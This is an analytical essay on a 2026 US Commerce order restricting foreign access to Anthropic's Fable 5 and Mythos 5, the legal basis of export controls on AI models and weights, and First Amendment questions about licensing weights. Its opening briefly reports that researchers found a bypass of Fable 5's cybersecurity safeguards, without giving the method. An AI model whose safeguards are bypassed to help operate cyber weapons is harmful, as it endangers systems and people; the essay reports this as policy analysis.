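The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards on cybersecurity work. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said the bypass was serious enough to help someone operate a cyber weapon. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents his account alongside the company's.

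An official gave a similar account in Axios' *Scoop* (2026): the administration first tried to get the company to pause the release, then turned to export controls. The official also said the models had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. BIS had also defended the diffusion rule partly on the ground that governments needed time to prepare for each new generation of models.

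Anthropic answered in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the bypass was narrow and that it had exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic later tested other models, and several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same.

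The two sides also disagree about what happened before the release. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its deployment.

Anthropic's evidence is more specific, because the company named the models and the government has published no evidence. But the comparison shows only that this bypass gave an attacker nothing new, not how likely someone was to find a better one. Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a universal bypass, one that opens up a wide range of a model's cyber abilities. Such a bypass would expose much more in Fable 5 than in the weaker models. The company replied that no developer can rule this out, so recalling models on this basis would halt nearly all new releases.

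They settled the matter with a technical fix and a set of promises. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, at the cost of stopping more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Lutnick's letter of June 30, which Sobhan (2026) describes in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, listed three undertakings by the company:

- to look for security risks and deal with them
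- to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- to report malicious activity

Anthropic's own list was more detailed. For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, the company promised government testers early access to the models and their safeguards. It also promised to notify officials of significant bypasses of safeguards, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work toward a voluntary industry standard.

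These promises go well beyond repairing one filter, because they give Commerce a part in the release of later models. Commerce lifted the license requirement on the two current models, but Lutnick reserved the right to restore it if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to meet its commitments, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026).

### How an is-informed letter works

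Lutnick's order was an "is-informed" letter, a notice from Commerce to one company that it needs a license for certain transactions. The name comes from the regulations, which allow a requirement to apply once BIS has informed the exporter of it. The letter takes effect on receipt, and BIS does not have to publish it, invite comments, or add the item to the Commerce Control List.

Letters of this kind belong to the end-use controls, which depend on what someone may do with an item, whatever its classification. Commerce has sent them fairly regularly to American makers of chips and chip-making equipment, naming Chinese customers who might be involved with weapons of mass destruction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that a broader, public restriction often follows. Anthropic's letter had a wider scope than those sent to chip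 companies, which typically cut off some customers in one country. It removed Anthropic's permission to serve any foreigner in the world.

An is-informed letter still has to concern an export, reexport or in-country transfer of an item subject to the regulations. The order to Anthropic was therefore lawful only if the models were subject to the regulations, giving a foreigner access to them counted as one of those transactions, and some provision authorized a license requirement this broad.

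### The two legal grounds

Lutnick cited two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One, section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. Because the power isn't limited to particular countries, it supports a worldwide requirement better than the other provision does.

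The other is section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license for specific transactions because of an unacceptable risk of diversion to a "military-intelligence" use or user. The section applies to a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in such countries might obtain the models, but did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. Mayer Brown thinks public information about the models' offensive abilities provides a factual basis for the finding of risk.

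Each provision makes up for a weakness in the other. Section 744.22(b) is designed for individual letters but is tied to named countries. Section 4817(b)(1) is not tied to named countries, but it concerns technologies that the government has identified as emerging. On June 18, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether Commerce had gone through the interagency and public notice process that they read section 4817 as requiring before Commerce can identify an emerging technology. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) lists all twelve questions.

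It is also uncertain what the letter controlled. Rozenshtein, writing before the text was public, distinguished between the model's weights, the dangerous answers it might give, and any access to the running model. Weights fit export law best, but a control on them would have affected only Anthropic's foreign employees. The answers might count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to develop or use items the regulations cover, such as tools for cyberattacks. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick restricted the two models by name, without mentioning individual answers or the controlled items they might help to make. The remaining reading is that the letter controlled access, on the assumption that an AI model is itself "technology". Mayer Brown says Commerce had never before asserted this.

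### The letter beside 4E091

Both measures required a license for advanced closed models and both applied worldwide, but they had little else in common.

| | 4E091 | Letter of June 12, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs a license | anyone exporting covered weights | Anthropic |
| What it covers | weights | two named models and access to them |
| Test for coverage | 10^26 training operations and the floating threshold | none made public |
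| Foreign customers using the model online | no license | license |
| Foreign employees in the United States | mostly exempt | license |
| Companies from allied countries | exception, with secure storage | no exception |
| Procedure | published rule, with comments invited | private letter, no notice or comment |
| Time before it took effect | four months for most provisions | none |
| What became of it | never enforced, removed after 22 months | enforced, withdrawn after 18 days |

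A developer could work out in advance, at least in outline, whether 4E091 would cover its model, but it could not have looked up whether it was about to receive a letter like Anthropic's. However, Lutnick's order responded to evidence about what a particular model might do, which is closer than an operation count to the basis Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to use. Officials did not publish that evidence, and the order would have been closer still if they had.

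Compared with the earlier weight control, the letter was strictest in its treatment of employees. BIS had exempted the regular staff of American companies from that control, but the letter required Anthropic to get a license before a foreign engineer could open the model, even to repair the safeguards that worried the government. Lutnick removed this restriction for Mythos 5 after two weeks.

According to Harvard Law Review, it is unlikely that Commerce could have avoided some of its legal difficulties by classifying the models under an ECCN, because BIS had rescinded the rule that created one for weights. That ECCN, 4E091, was in fact still legally in effect in June 2026, and Commerce could have announced that it would start enforcing it. But this would have had almost no effect on Fable 5, because foreign customers were using the model on Anthropic's servers and receiving no weights.

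### Objections to the letter

The House members who wrote to Lutnick were mainly concerned that the standard was not public. They asked whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability, whether Commerce had tested them all the same way, and what would lead it to lift the requirement. According to Axios and Baran, the later letters rest on Anthropic's commitments and a new evaluation of diversion risk. Neither gives other developers a standard they can apply to their own models.

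Without a standard, it was hard to refute the suspicion that the administration had singled out a company it disliked. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. Two weeks later, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. Officials were evidently worried about more than one company, which weakens the suspicion somewhat, though Anthropic had received an order backed by penalties rather than a request.

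Another objection is that the requirement covers every foreign person but rests on a provision tied to a short list of countries, which Mayer Brown calls "without precedent." Commerce could argue that a ban limited to users in China and Russia would have been easy to evade, because an intelligence officer can open an account from anywhere. That is a fair point about online services, but it would also justify restricting American customers, whom the letter left free to use the models. An intelligence service that can pose as a customer in Canada can also pose as one in California. The risk of evasion also does not explain a restriction on the British government's own testers.

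The most disputed step is treating access as an export. BIS concluded in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and Mayer Brown notes that companies have widely relied on those opinions. BIS also wrote in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology is not a "release" of it, and a deemed export requires a release. Someone who uses Fable 5 never sees the weights, the architecture or the code. Harvard Law Review expects Commerce to reply that a rival could collect enough answers to distill the model, but it points out that engineers can also reconstruct source code from object code with enough work, and the regulations still exclude object code from deemed exports. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as an unprecedented extension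 of export law to the use of a model. The House would hardly have needed to pass a bill on remote access in January if BIS already had that power. BIS's later conduct also supports the older view, because in November 2026 it limited the computing power that Chinese companies can rent by requiring licenses for the chips, not for the rental.

Harvard Law Review also suggests that Anthropic could have invoked the exemption for published software, since so many people were using Fable 5. This argument seems weaker, because customers had permission to use a service but had no copy of the model to pass on.

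The order did some damage abroad that its withdrawal could not undo. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and a reason for the European Union to build its own models. BIS had hoped for the opposite when it left online access open in January 2025.

### The defense

Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler defended the letter in July before the House Committee on Foreign Affairs, in testimony reported by S&P Global (2026). Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about a news report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had complained to the White House. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny the report. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. For the analysis itself, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's office for testing AI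 models.

Anthropic says testers from that same office agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extraordinarily strong, both before and after the new filter. Both statements can be true, since strong safeguards may still be too weak for a model this capable. But the office's assessment is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it supported the order.

Kessler also confirmed that the letter had not gone through interagency review and said that none was required. The State, Defense and Energy Departments review export license applications, but BIS does not need their formal approval to tell a company that it must apply for a license. This is a reasonable account of how is-informed letters usually work, but it does not fully answer the June 18 letter, in which the members asked about the process for identifying an emerging technology under section 4817. If the requirement's worldwide reach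 depended on that section, the usual practice for letters to chip companies does not show that Commerce could skip the process.

There is also a practical case for acting by letter. Fable 5 was already in public use, and BIS could not have written and published a rule in an afternoon. A letter is easier to withdraw, too. The restriction on Anthropic ended once the two sides reached an agreement, whereas 4E091 stayed in the regulations for a year and a half after Commerce disowned it. But the speed of a letter makes mistakes more damaging, because a company has to comply before it can contest the facts.

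As a middle course, Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could put models with stated technical characteristics into ECCN 0Y521, a temporary category for items the agency wants to control before it has written a permanent entry. Developers would then at least know which characteristics concerned the government.

Under Secretary Kessler expected the government to write more rules on the release of frontier models but told the committee that more regulation did not equate to more national security. For now, he pointed to President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, under which developers can voluntarily give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. When Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could compel the next company to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A developer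 that stays out of the voluntary program therefore risks receiving a letter of its own. Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was increasingly making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply equally to everyone.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose, California, sued the government over the order on June 23 in the federal district court in Washington. The company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and had built its platform on Fable 5. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. It asked the judge to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction against enforcement in the meantime. It called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential", saying competitors would move ahead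 while its developers had no access.

Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under ECRA and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for most US sanctions, and had violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic was not a party to the suit and publicly thanked the administration for working to resolve the matter quickly. It reached a settlement a week later, from which it had more to gain than from a long case against the department that could license its products.

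Legion dropped the suit after its developers regained access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a July 31 notice from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI services "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The suit ended without a ruling on that question or on whether access to a model is an export, so Commerce could send another such letter on the same legal theory.

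## Whether weights are software or technology

US export law distinguishes commodities, which are mostly physical goods, from software and technology. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic named two models but did not classify them as any of these. BIS had listed model weights as technology under entry 4E091 in January 2025 without giving a reason, and that entry ended in November 2026. The classification affects who may handle weights inside the United States, and it may determine whether the EAR cover them.

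### The definitions

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms*, part 772 of the regulations, defines "software" as "one or more 'programs' or 'microprograms' fixed in any tangible medium of expression". A "program" is "a sequence of instructions to carry out a process" in, or convertible into, a form that a computer can execute. A "microprogram" is a sequence of more elementary instructions that a processor keeps in special storage, so all software under this definition consists of instructions.

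The regulations distinguish two forms of software, source code and object code. Source code is a "convenient expression" of a process, which programmers write and can read. A programming system compiles source code into object code, which a computer executes.

"Technology" is "information necessary for" the development, production or use of an item, or for related work such as installation and repair. Under a note to the definition, the information can take any form, such as blueprints, diagrams, models, formulae and tables. For example, a jet engine is a commodity, the drawings needed to build it are technology, and the program that regulates its fuel is software.

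Officials did not write these definitions for neural networks. BIS revised its definitions of "technology" and several related terms in a June 2016 rule (Federal Register, 2016), partly to align them with the State Department's terms for weapons exports.

### Two descriptions in one rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in its explanation of the diffusion rule that "AI models are software programs" made up of mathematical operations. It described weights as numerical parameters within these programs that are adjusted during training. By that description, weights would seem to belong with other software in group D of the control list.

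BIS put the weights in group E, which covers technology. It discussed them under the heading "AI Model Weights Technology Controls", and the line in entry 4E091 that rules out Strategic Trade Authorization refers to "technology". The exemption for employees also suggests that BIS did not consider weights object code, since the deemed-export rule does not cover object code and no exemption would have been needed. ArentFox Schiff followed the classification and described foreign-made weights under the rule as "non-US technology".

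Other parts of the rule were less definite. BIS listed weights in License Exception AIA under "eligible software and technology" without saying which they were. The entry for "model weights" in part 772 only referred to 4E091.

The two descriptions don't strictly contradict each other, since a program could be software while a set of numbers inside it is something else. But BIS didn't argue this, and it would be an odd way to treat most programs. For example, an exporter would be unlikely to classify a spell-checker as software and its word list as technology.

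### The case for software

A weights file's only function is to be part of a running model. People don't generally study it for information the way an engineer studies a blueprint. Weights also do much of what written instructions do in an ordinary program. Two language models can share nearly all their code and still differ greatly in ability because their weights differ.

The word "instructions" makes the definition of software hard to apply to weights. A weight is a number, such as 0.37. The instruction to multiply an input by that number is in the code, so a computer that has only the weights file has nothing to execute. In this respect the file is more like a digital photograph, which needs a viewing program but isn't a program itself.

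Some file formats store a model's architecture along with its weights, so these files contain something like instructions. But BIS defined the "parameters" in 4E091 as values learned during training, which do not include the architecture.

If weights are software, it is also unclear whether they are source code or object code. They resemble object code because a machine uses them directly and a person can learn almost nothing by looking at them. However, object code is by definition compiled from source code, and weights are not. They resemble source code because developers can change a model by training its existing weights further, whereas a programmer who wants to change a compiled program normally goes back to the source code. Object code still seems the closer match, because 2.8 trillion numbers are not the "convenient expression" that the definition of source code requires.

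### The case for technology

Weights are technology only if someone needs the information in them to develop, produce or use an item. The obvious item is the model itself, since nobody can operate Claude Fable 5 without its weights, and "use" in the regulations includes operation. But the weights are part of the model, as an engine is part of a car, and information about operating a machine is normally separate from the machine.

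The argument works better when the weights are used to build another model. Moonshot built Kimi K3.1 Pro by training K3's weights further, so it needed those weights to produce the new model. A note to the definition supports the argument by treating an existing item with a changed design as a new item, and technology for the changed design as technology for the new item. This reading is fairly natural for a company that plans to train the weights further, but less so for someone who only wants to run the model as it is, which was a large part of what worried BIS.

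Weights might also count as controlled technology because of the harmful things a model could help someone make. An existing entry, 4E001.c, covers technology for developing "intrusion software", roughly programs that defeat a computer's defenses. The weights of a model that writes exploits are useful for this but not necessary, since hackers wrote such programs long before they had AI. The entry also doesn't apply to disclosing vulnerabilities or responding to cyber incidents, which are other uses of these models.

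The structure of the control list poses a problem for all three arguments. An entry in group E normally identifies the item that the technology is for. For instance, 4E001 covers technology for certain computers, and 5E002 covers technology for encryption equipment. The list had no entry for AI models as such, so 4E091 controlled weights without naming any item that they were needed for.

Many technology controls also cover only "required" technology, meaning the portion "peculiarly responsible" for reaching a controlled level of performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives the example of a product that is controlled only if it runs at 400 megahertz or more. If production methods A, B and C get it to 399 megahertz, and adding D and E gets it to 400, only D and E are required technology. Weights would easily meet this definition if the list had an entry for AI models above some level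 of performance, since they account for most of a model's performance.

The definition of technology in part 772 of the regulations uses "necessary", as does the statute, ECRA. Mayer Brown says the regulations use "required" instead, but that is a separate term with its own definition. The firm's main point, that Commerce has to be able to say what the weights are necessary or required for, holds under either word.

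The note that lists "models" among the forms of technology doesn't settle whether weights are technology, because it is only about the form that information can take. A railway timetable is a table, for example, but it is technology only if someone needs it to make or use an item. Mayer Brown traces the word "models" in the note back to at least 1996, before AI models in today's sense existed. It appears between "diagrams" and "formulae", so officials probably meant physical mock-ups or sets of equations. Old words can still cover new things, and "tables", which the note also lists, would describe a weights file quite accurately anyway.

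### The case for neither

On the most literal reading, a weights file is just data. It contains no instructions, so it is not software, and it doesn't explain how to make or use anything, so it is not technology either.

If this view is correct, an ordinary commercial export of weights would need no license from the Bureau of Industry and Security until a rule named them. Under a note in section 734.3 of the Export Administration Regulations, information outside the definition of "technology" is not subject to the regulations, apart from the rules on foreign boycotts. Most end-use controls would not apply either, because they too cover only items subject to the regulations. One exception is section 744.6, which restricts the support that American people and companies may give to weapons of mass destruction or foreign military intelligence, even when the items involved are outside the regulations.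 Treasury Department sanctions might also prevent a sale to Iran.

A court would probably be reluctant to accept this argument, because the most valuable part of a model would escape control while the much less valuable code around it remained covered. A company could also get around controls on other software by moving as much of a program as possible into a data file. Still, the argument has become more important since BIS removed 4E091. Between January 2025 and November 2026, BIS could answer that it had named weights on the list. Now it would have to rely on the general definitions.

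### One engineer and one file

Suppose an American lab gives its weights file to a visiting engineer in San Francisco who is an Indian citizen without US permanent residence. The engineer is not an employee, so the staff exemption under 4E091 would not apply. Suppose also that sending these weights to India requires a license and that no license exception is available.

**The weights are technology.** Giving the engineer the file is a deemed export to India, so the lab needs a license beforehand, even if the engineer never leaves California. The legal term for this is a "release", which occurs when a foreign person inspects something in a way that reveals the technology, or receives the technology in an oral or written exchange. If the engineer later takes a laptop with the file to Bangalore, that is an ordinary export and also needs a license.

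If the weights are source code, the result is the same as if they are technology, because the deemed-export rule covers both. The lab needs a license before it shares the file in San Francisco and before anyone takes it to India.

If the weights are object code, a lab can give the file to a visiting engineer without a license, and the engineer can work with it in California for years. A license is required only when someone sends or carries the file out of the country. The engineer would have a complete copy throughout the visit and could upload it abroad in a few hours. Doing so would be illegal, but nobody could get the weights back.

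| Weights classified as | Sharing the file in San Francisco | Taking it to Bangalore |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | license | license |
| Source code | license | license |
| Object code | no license | license |
| Data in neither category | no license | no license |

This contrast is the best practical argument for BIS's choice, because a rule that applied only at the border would have come too late for a file that anyone can copy. Because permanent employees were exempt, most AI labs did not need licenses for their foreign staff. For those employees, the regional stability control worked much as if BIS had classified the weights as object code. Classifying them as technology mattered mainly for visitors, customers' staff and the employees of companies from other countries.

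The definition of a release is unclear in some cases. An engineer who scrolls through a weights file learns almost nothing, so it is hard to say that the inspection "reveals" technology. Someone who maintains a lab's computers may be able to copy the weights but never do so. BIS has held since 2016 that potential access is not a release, which suggests that this person needs no license. The lab would still have to know whether the person had opened the file.

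### Encrypted copies and their keys

Section 734.18 contains an exemption that seems to have had little place in the debate about weights, although it could matter a great deal. Sending, carrying or storing technology or software is not an export at all if four conditions hold:

- The material is unclassified.
- It stays encrypted all the way from the sender to the intended recipient, and no third party gets the means to decrypt it.
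- The encryption meets a US government standard or is at least as effective.
- Nobody intentionally stores the material in a country under a US arms embargo.

Under the encryption exemption, the sender and the recipient can be the same company, so a developer could keep an encrypted backup of its weights on a rented server in Brazil, provided that the cloud company did not have the key. In the diffusion rule, BIS changed only section 734.9 in this part of the regulations and did not change the exemption. The backup would have needed neither a license nor a license exception, so the exception's conditions on guards, windows and staff vetting would not have applied.

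The encryption exemption covers technology, source code and object code, so whether it applies to weights does not depend on which of the three they are. It does not mention commodities, so if BIS decided to treat weights like physical goods, sending an encrypted copy to a foreign server would be an export.

The exemption covers the weights while they are stored encrypted, but someone has to decrypt them to run the model. Once they are unencrypted on the Brazilian server, the exemption no longer covers their storage. The regulations also control decryption keys and passwords, which they call "access information". Anyone who passes on a key, knowing that it will lead to an unauthorized release, needs the same permission as for the material itself. For this purpose, a release includes the release of object code. A lab that needed permission to send the weights to a buyer in Dubai could not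 avoid the requirement by emailing them encrypted and then giving the buyer the password by phone.

### License exceptions and foreign products

Some license exceptions also depend on whether an item is software or technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security has two exceptions for advanced chips, Notified Advanced Computing and Advanced Computing Authorized. Both cover certain encryption software that goes with the chips but no technology. License Exception ENC covers some encryption software and some encryption technology, under separate terms.

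Whether weights were software or technology made little difference to license exceptions while 4E091 was in force, because AIA was the only exception open to weights. But the entry barred the use of Strategic Trade Authorization for "technology" specified in it, so an exporter who believed that weights were software could have argued that the bar did not apply. The argument would have been risky, since BIS had called everything in the entry technology.

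Software and technology differ more in how the rules treat US content in foreign products. Foreign software that contains controlled US software is generally outside the EAR if the US part makes up no more than 25 percent of its value. The limit is 10 percent for a few destinations, and some items get no allowance. The same percentages apply to foreign technology mixed with US technology, but the company must first send BIS a report explaining its valuation and wait 30 days for any objection.

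Suppose a French company builds a US developer's weights into a fraud-detection program that it sells for $1 million. If the weights are worth $200,000, they make up 20 percent of the program's value. If weights are software, the company could argue that the program is exempt and sell it to a bank in India without a US license. If they are technology, neither rule applies, because neither covers US technology inside foreign software. The weights would remain subject to the EAR as a US item, and the company would probably need a license.

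As of April 2026, BIS had not added 4E091 to the list of items without an allowance. Classifying weights as software would therefore have left a gap, which a buyer could have widened by raising the price of the finished product. BIS would presumably have closed the gap once someone tried to exploit it. Still, the gap is a sign that the software rules suit ordinary components better than an item BIS wanted to track everywhere.

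### Cloud software and the June letter

BIS has said in advisory opinions on cloud software that remote use is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. If a closed AI model is software, these opinions fit it well, because the customer gets answers while the program, including its weights, stays on the developer's servers.

Commerce has a slightly stronger argument for controlling access to the model if the model is technology, because technology can be released in a conversation, without anyone sending a file. But the customer would still have to learn the controlled information, and someone who chats with Fable 5 doesn't learn its weights.

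On its face, the June letter did not require Commerce to decide whether weights are software or technology, because the military intelligence provision it cited applies to any item subject to the regulations.

The letter's requirements, though, only make sense if the models are technology or source code. It covered foreign employees in the United States through the deemed export rule, which does not apply to object code. According to Mayer Brown, it also treated online access as a "release", which in this context means revealing technology or source code. Yet Commerce did not show that the models met the definition of technology, because it did not identify any item that they were necessary to develop, produce or use.

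Mayer Brown suggests a narrower reading, in which Commerce was concerned with the models' offensive outputs and was not claiming jurisdiction over AI models in general. The controlled technology would then be something like a working method for breaking into a computer, and whether the weights are software or technology would remain unsettled. This reading fits the definitions better, but it doesn't fit a letter that required a license for every use of the models by a foreigner, including harmless tasks such as translating a recipe.

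If the models are software, Commerce might instead have argued that a customer's login to Fable 5 is a "software key", a code that lets someone use a program. Since December 2024, BIS has controlled these keys in the same way as the programs they unlock. The argument looks weak, because BIS wrote the provision for keys to software that the customer has received or will receive, and someone who logs in to an online service never gets a copy.

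### Whether BIS can settle it by listing weights

BIS has settled similar questions by regulation before. In a note to entry 5D002, it says that it controls encryption software "because of its functional capacity, and not because of any informational value". BIS therefore treats encryption software like a commodity for licensing purposes, even though it is software. BIS also gave encryption code its own definition of an export, which includes posting it online where people abroad can download it, unless the poster takes adequate precautions. The note's distinction between function and information also matters in the dispute over whether code is speech.

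The reasoning in that note would suit model weights. BIS was worried about what people could do by running a model, not what they might learn from reading its weights. If BIS followed the encryption precedent, it would treat weights as functional goods, not technology. It would then have to write a special rule for sharing them with foreigners inside the United States, since the deemed-export rule covers neither commodities nor object code.

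The "cryptographic activation token", an item that switches on encryption features in a product, is a precedent for treating weights as technology. BIS lists it as equipment under 5A002, as software under 5D002 and as technology under 5E002. Like a set of weights, such a token may do nothing on its own but give another product an ability that BIS controls. Its listing under 5E002 suggests that BIS has been willing to call something technology because of what it enables, even if it doesn't teach anyone anything.

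Naming "parameters" in an entry on the list therefore tells exporters that a license may be necessary, whether weights are software or technology. BIS can also act quickly, because ECRA lets it change the list without asking for comments first.

BIS gets its power from ECRA, however, which has its own definition of technology. According to Mayer Brown, that definition includes information necessary to develop, produce or use a commodity, software or other technology. If a court found that weights were not technology, software or a commodity, listing them would not give BIS the authority to control them. That outcome seems unlikely, because the three categories together are broad and BIS would need to fit weights into only one. A court would more plausibly accept the control on sending weights abroad but reject the stricter rules that apply only to technology, such as the one on deemed exports.

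An exporter can't resolve the uncertainty by asking BIS for a classification. Under section 734.3(d), nobody may rely on a classification or an advisory opinion as a decision that an item is subject to the EAR. BIS would still have to choose between software and technology if it used 0Y521, the temporary category that Mayer Brown recommends for AI models, because the Y stands for a product group. The category would be 0D521 for software or 0E521 for technology.

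BIS could avoid most of these problems by following its encryption rules more closely than it did in 2025. It could name weights as a separate kind of item and state whether showing them to a foreign engineer is an export, whether an encrypted backup abroad needs a license, and how to count them inside a foreign product. The entry for 4E091 only implied an answer to the first question and did not address the other two.

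## Whether licensing weights would restrict speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from abridging the freedom of speech. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which stop people from speaking instead of punishing them afterward. The classic example is a license required before publishing. A license requirement for posting a weights file online is therefore a prior restraint if the file counts as speech, but if the file is only a working part of a machine, the government can regulate it much as it regulates chips.

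BIS largely avoided this problem in the diffusion rule by exempting published weights. A control on open-weight models would face the problem directly, because it would restrict publication. The US government tried this kind of control on encryption software in the 1990s.

### The encryption cases

As a graduate student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein developed an encryption method called Snuffle. He wanted to publish a paper about it, its source code and instructions in English. The State Department, which then controlled encryption as a munition, replied that all three needed a license, though it later dropped that requirement for the paper. In December 1996, President Clinton moved control of nonmilitary encryption to the Commerce Department, which wrote special rules for it in the EAR. These rules counted online posting as an export and dropped the usual exception for publicly available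 software. They required a license to export source code on a floppy disk but not in a printed book.

Marilyn Hall Patel, a federal judge in California, ruled against the government in August 1997 but suspended the order during the appeal, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, sided with Bernstein by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999).

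The judges first had to decide whether source code is expression. Cryptographers had testified that they use it to explain their ideas precisely, and the majority compared this to mathematicians' use of equations. The government argued that it was controlling the code only for what it does, since source code can direct a computer without conveying anything to its user. The majority answered that people write source code for other people to read, and that expression does not lose its protection just because it also has a useful function.

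The majority then examined the licensing system. Officials could refuse a license whenever an export might conflict with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", which the judges considered hardly any limit at all. They also applied three safeguards from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court decision on film censorship:

- The censor must decide within a short, fixed time.
- A court must be able to review the decision quickly.
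- The censor must go to court to suppress the speech, and must prove its case there.

The encryption rules failed the first two safeguards. Commerce had 90 days to decide but could refer an application to the President, who had no deadline, and an applicant who lost could not go to court. The majority did not decide whether the third applied.

The judges stressed that their holding was narrow. They did not consider all software expressive, and they gave no opinion on object code. But they left in place an order that also covered object code and encryption technology, because they would not rewrite the regulations line by line to save the valid parts.

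Judge Thomas Nelson dissented, arguing that nearly everyone who obtains encryption code wants to keep messages secret and has no interest in discussing the code. He therefore considered exporting it more like supplying a tool than speaking. He thought Bernstein might still have a claim about the academic use of Snuffle, but not one against the regulations as a whole.

The majority's opinion in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999) is no longer law. The Ninth Circuit withdrew it on September 30, 1999, so that a larger panel could rehear the case.

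Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a course website to show students how computers work. Commerce decided that four of the five programs he submitted were on the control list. It allowed the export of a printed textbook chapter that contained encryption code but said an electronic copy would need a license if it included controlled software. Junger lost in the trial court, which thought the code's function outweighed its expressive side.

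The Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000) reversed that decision. The judges held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. They compared it to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. The code's function mattered only when a court weighed the government's reasons for regulating it. The judges accepted that national security can outweigh free speech but found that the record did not settle whether it did in this case. They sent the case back to the trial court because Commerce had just changed its rules.

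The new rules, issued in January 2000, allowed people to post publicly available encryption source code without a license if they notified the government. This removed most of what the two professors had objected to, and the larger Ninth Circuit panel never ruled. The Belfer Center also covers a third case, *Karn v. Department of State*, and describes the courts as split.

*Junger* still binds federal trial courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, but most leading American AI developers are in California, where *Bernstein* is no longer binding. Neither encryption case left a standing appeals ruling that requiring a license to publish code is unconstitutional, and neither decided anything about files that people don't read. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, goes further than these cases when it calls the protection of code as speech a genuine constitutional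 barrier to restrictions on published weights.

### Weights as something people share and study

The best argument for protecting weights follows the reasoning in *Junger*. Researchers publish weights so that others can repeat their experiments, trace how a model arrives at an answer, or train it further and publish the result. An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) makes a similar point about safety research, as BIS did in the diffusion rule. The companies behind the letter have a commercial interest in open models, but researchers do use the models in these ways.

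Licensing weights might restrict speech even though the file is unreadable. Nobody reads the numbers in a video file either, and requiring a license for films would plainly restrict speech. On this view, the expression is what appears when someone runs the file. In Lawfare in July 2024, Paradis argues that language models have a clear claim to be "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity, but concedes that the point is contestable.

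Another argument concerns the people who use a model. In *Why the First Amendment Protects AI*, Barthold (2026) argues that AI outputs are protected and that states have only narrow room to regulate them. If the outputs are protected, a limit on weights restricts a tool for producing protected material, as a limit on printing presses would. This argument is stronger against a ban on running models than against an export license requirement, because Americans could still use a model that its developer is not allowed to publish.

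### Weights as something that works

Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that First Amendment protection depends on communication between people. People express ideas to each other in source code, whereas weights mainly serve as instructions for a machine. Weights fit the EAR's definition of "instructions" poorly, but this argument relies only on the fact that people share weights in order to run them.

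Model weights differ greatly from Snuffle's source code, which filled fewer than four printed pages and could not encrypt anything until someone added a missing component. At a thousand numbers to a page, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would fill 2.8 billion pages. A reader could learn little from those pages, but the weights file is ready to run. A training algorithm set the numbers, so no author chose them to make a point.

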